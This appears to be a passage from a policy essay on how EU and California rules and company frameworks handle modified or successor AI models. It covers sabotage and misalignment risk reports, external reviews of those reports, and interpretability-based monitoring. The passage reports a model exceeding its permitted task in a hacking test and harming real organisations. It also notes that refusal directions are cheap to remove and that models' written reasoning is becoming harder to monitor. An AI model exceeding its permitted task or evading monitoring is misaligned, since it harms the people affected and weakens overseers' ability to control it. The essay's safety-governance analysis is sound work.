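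Different rules apply when someone outside the company modifies the model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, the modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification, so the modifier does not have to repeat the original developer's work.

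The computing power used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of whether a safety analysis still holds. Removing a model's refusal direction, for example, takes almost no training. If the threshold were low enough to count every small change, though, the AI Office could receive about 200 reports a day from new providers for the Qwen family alone, and would struggle to read them. A rule that also covered the deliberate removal of safeguards would catch more dangerous variants without applying to every hobbyist.

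### California's law and companies' own triggers

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. They must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, though they can choose whether to include internal evidence.

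These rules may not last. In October, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* about a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would override much of state law.

Early company frameworks set numerical triggers for reassessing models. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a fresh assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning, and Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for one after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy relies more on a regular schedule. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and also assesses capabilities at each release. The policy requires external review of the risk reports only in certain circumstances.

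The non-profit evaluation group METR (2026) considers regular reviews of a whole company a much more promising way to assess misalignment than the usual review of one model at its public release. Regular reviews can cover models that staff use before release, and evaluators can compare several versions at once. But a new version could be in use for months before the next review, so checks at release are still necessary.

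### How Anthropic argues from earlier models

Anthropic has extended its conclusions from one model to others in several reports. In 2025 it argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. Its February 2026 argument about models automating AI research was more limited and, according to METR (2026), covered Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model".

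An argument that a model cannot do something generally applies to weaker models too, but an argument that it is not inclined to do something is harder to extend to weaker or stronger models, because a weaker model can have worse tendencies.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses tendencies directly, with four arguments that the company's models are free of severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. The arguments are based, one each, on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training that the new models received, and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic concludes from each argument that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely".

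Combining arguments this way works best if they do not share a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers estimate from earlier models that one new model in 20 is misaligned, and that the alignment tests miss half of the misaligned models but never flag an aligned one. A model that passes has a 2.6 per cent chance of being misaligned. But if the earlier models looked safe partly because the same tests missed their faults, the true rate among new models might be one in five, and a model that passes would have an 11 per cent chance of being misaligned. Months of real use provide a partly independent check, since users put models in situations that the tests did not cover.

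Anthropic gives some weight to evidence from inside a model. In its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it listed an exploratory interpretability investigation among its reasons for thinking that the model could not undermine the alignment tests. It used this evidence to support behavioural tests, and presented experience with earlier models as a separate argument.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would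 detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions.

Their reasoning makes it risky to apply the July conclusion to later models. If risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, each more capable successor weakens the argument, even if its training and behaviour stay the same. The argument may already be close to its limit for automated research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risks from automated research were low for the mid-July models, but those models may already have crossed the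 early warning threshold.

### Who can look inside

Developers can examine the activations of their own models, and anyone with suitable computers can do the same for models with public weights. Outsiders cannot examine the activations of most models that companies offer only as a service.

Outside evaluators of those models therefore rely on the models' behaviour, information from the developer and comparisons with earlier models. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, but the results were consistent with progress roughly in line with the existing trend.

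METR (2026) assessed the successor model, Mythos 5.1, mainly from information supplied by Anthropic and what it knew about earlier models. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days to test the model and read its written reasoning. The EU Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Ten days may be enough for a preliminary check of capabilities, but it leaves little time to investigate a successor's tendencies, even with access to activations.

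Anthropic has since given some outsiders much more access. On 15 October it announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information.

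Anthropic used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. The redactions protect trade secrets, but other overseers cannot check the missing evidence or apply it to another company's models.

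Independent evaluators with interpretability skills may also be hard to find. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes talks between OpenAI and the interpretability company Goodfire over a partnership or acquisition. Under the EU Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company whose model it examines. An acquisition would rule Goodfire out as an independent evaluator of OpenAI's models, and a partnership might too.

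### What Anthropic now wants from interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), team researcher Lindsey explained that it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring models for misalignment that they do not express in words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues to study how models think and how their training generalises.

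Models' written reasoning may become less informative in newer versions. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator who accepts a new version because its answers and written reasoning resemble its predecessor's may therefore be relying on evidence that gets weaker with each version.

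Recent incidents provide the other reason. In a UK government test of hacking skills, Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates why. Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which interpretability can help establish.

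Both priorities involve a lot of work on particular models. A monitor that reads activations may need a new threshold for each version, and Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about six months. The findings of an investigation may be easier to reuse across models if they identify a cause in the training data, because developers can then check every other model trained on the same data. Lindsey also warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Good behaviour after such training is therefore limited evidence of how a version will behave in a new setting.

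Regulators have some reason to hesitate to require internal evidence. Barez and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether current internal methods are suitable and sufficient for important failures that behavioural methods handle badly. A mandatory probe that does not work could give false reassurance. A more modest rule would let companies rely on other evidence, but require any that rely on internal analysis of the parent model to show that it still works on the new one.

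### A hospital fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a European hospital downloads Google's Gemma 3 27B and fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of its own records to draft discharge letters. It keeps the new weights private, partly because they might reveal details about patients.

Much of the reference analysis already exists. Google DeepMind published the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released a reader for the same model. The hospital, or a contractor with access to its weights, could apply both to the new variant. Google and outside researchers have only the parent's weights, so they could not do this, and a regulator would need the hospital to provide access.

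Hardly anyone has to use that analysis. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and Google trained the 27-billion-weight model on about 14 trillion tokens:

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The parent's training compute is below the 10²⁵ operations at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the Code's safety chapter would not normally apply to the parent. It is also far below California's threshold. The hospital's fine-tuning takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. One third of the parent's training compute is roughly 90,000 times that amount, so the hospital does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model.

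If the software helps to diagnose or treat patients, medical-device law may also require the hospital to provide evidence that the finished product is safe for that purpose. This evidence would normally come from testing the product, which the hospital could do without examining the model's activations.

If the model were a larger open one, above the systemic-risk threshold, a developer that had signed the Code would have to make its safeguards sufficiently robust against attacks that use fine-tuning. It would also have to help people who modify the model report serious incidents, so a fault in the hospital's variant could lead to a new assessment of the parent. But the developer would not have to examine the hospital's variant.

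With little work, the hospital could still run the same letters through both models, compare the readings from the parent's dictionary, and build a new refusal direction for the variant. These checks would indicate whether the published tools still fit the variant, though they would not rule out a hidden fault.

If the hospital had instead fine-tuned a closed model through a company's online service, it would have no access to the weights, so only the company could run these checks. The hospital would need to ask for them in its contract.
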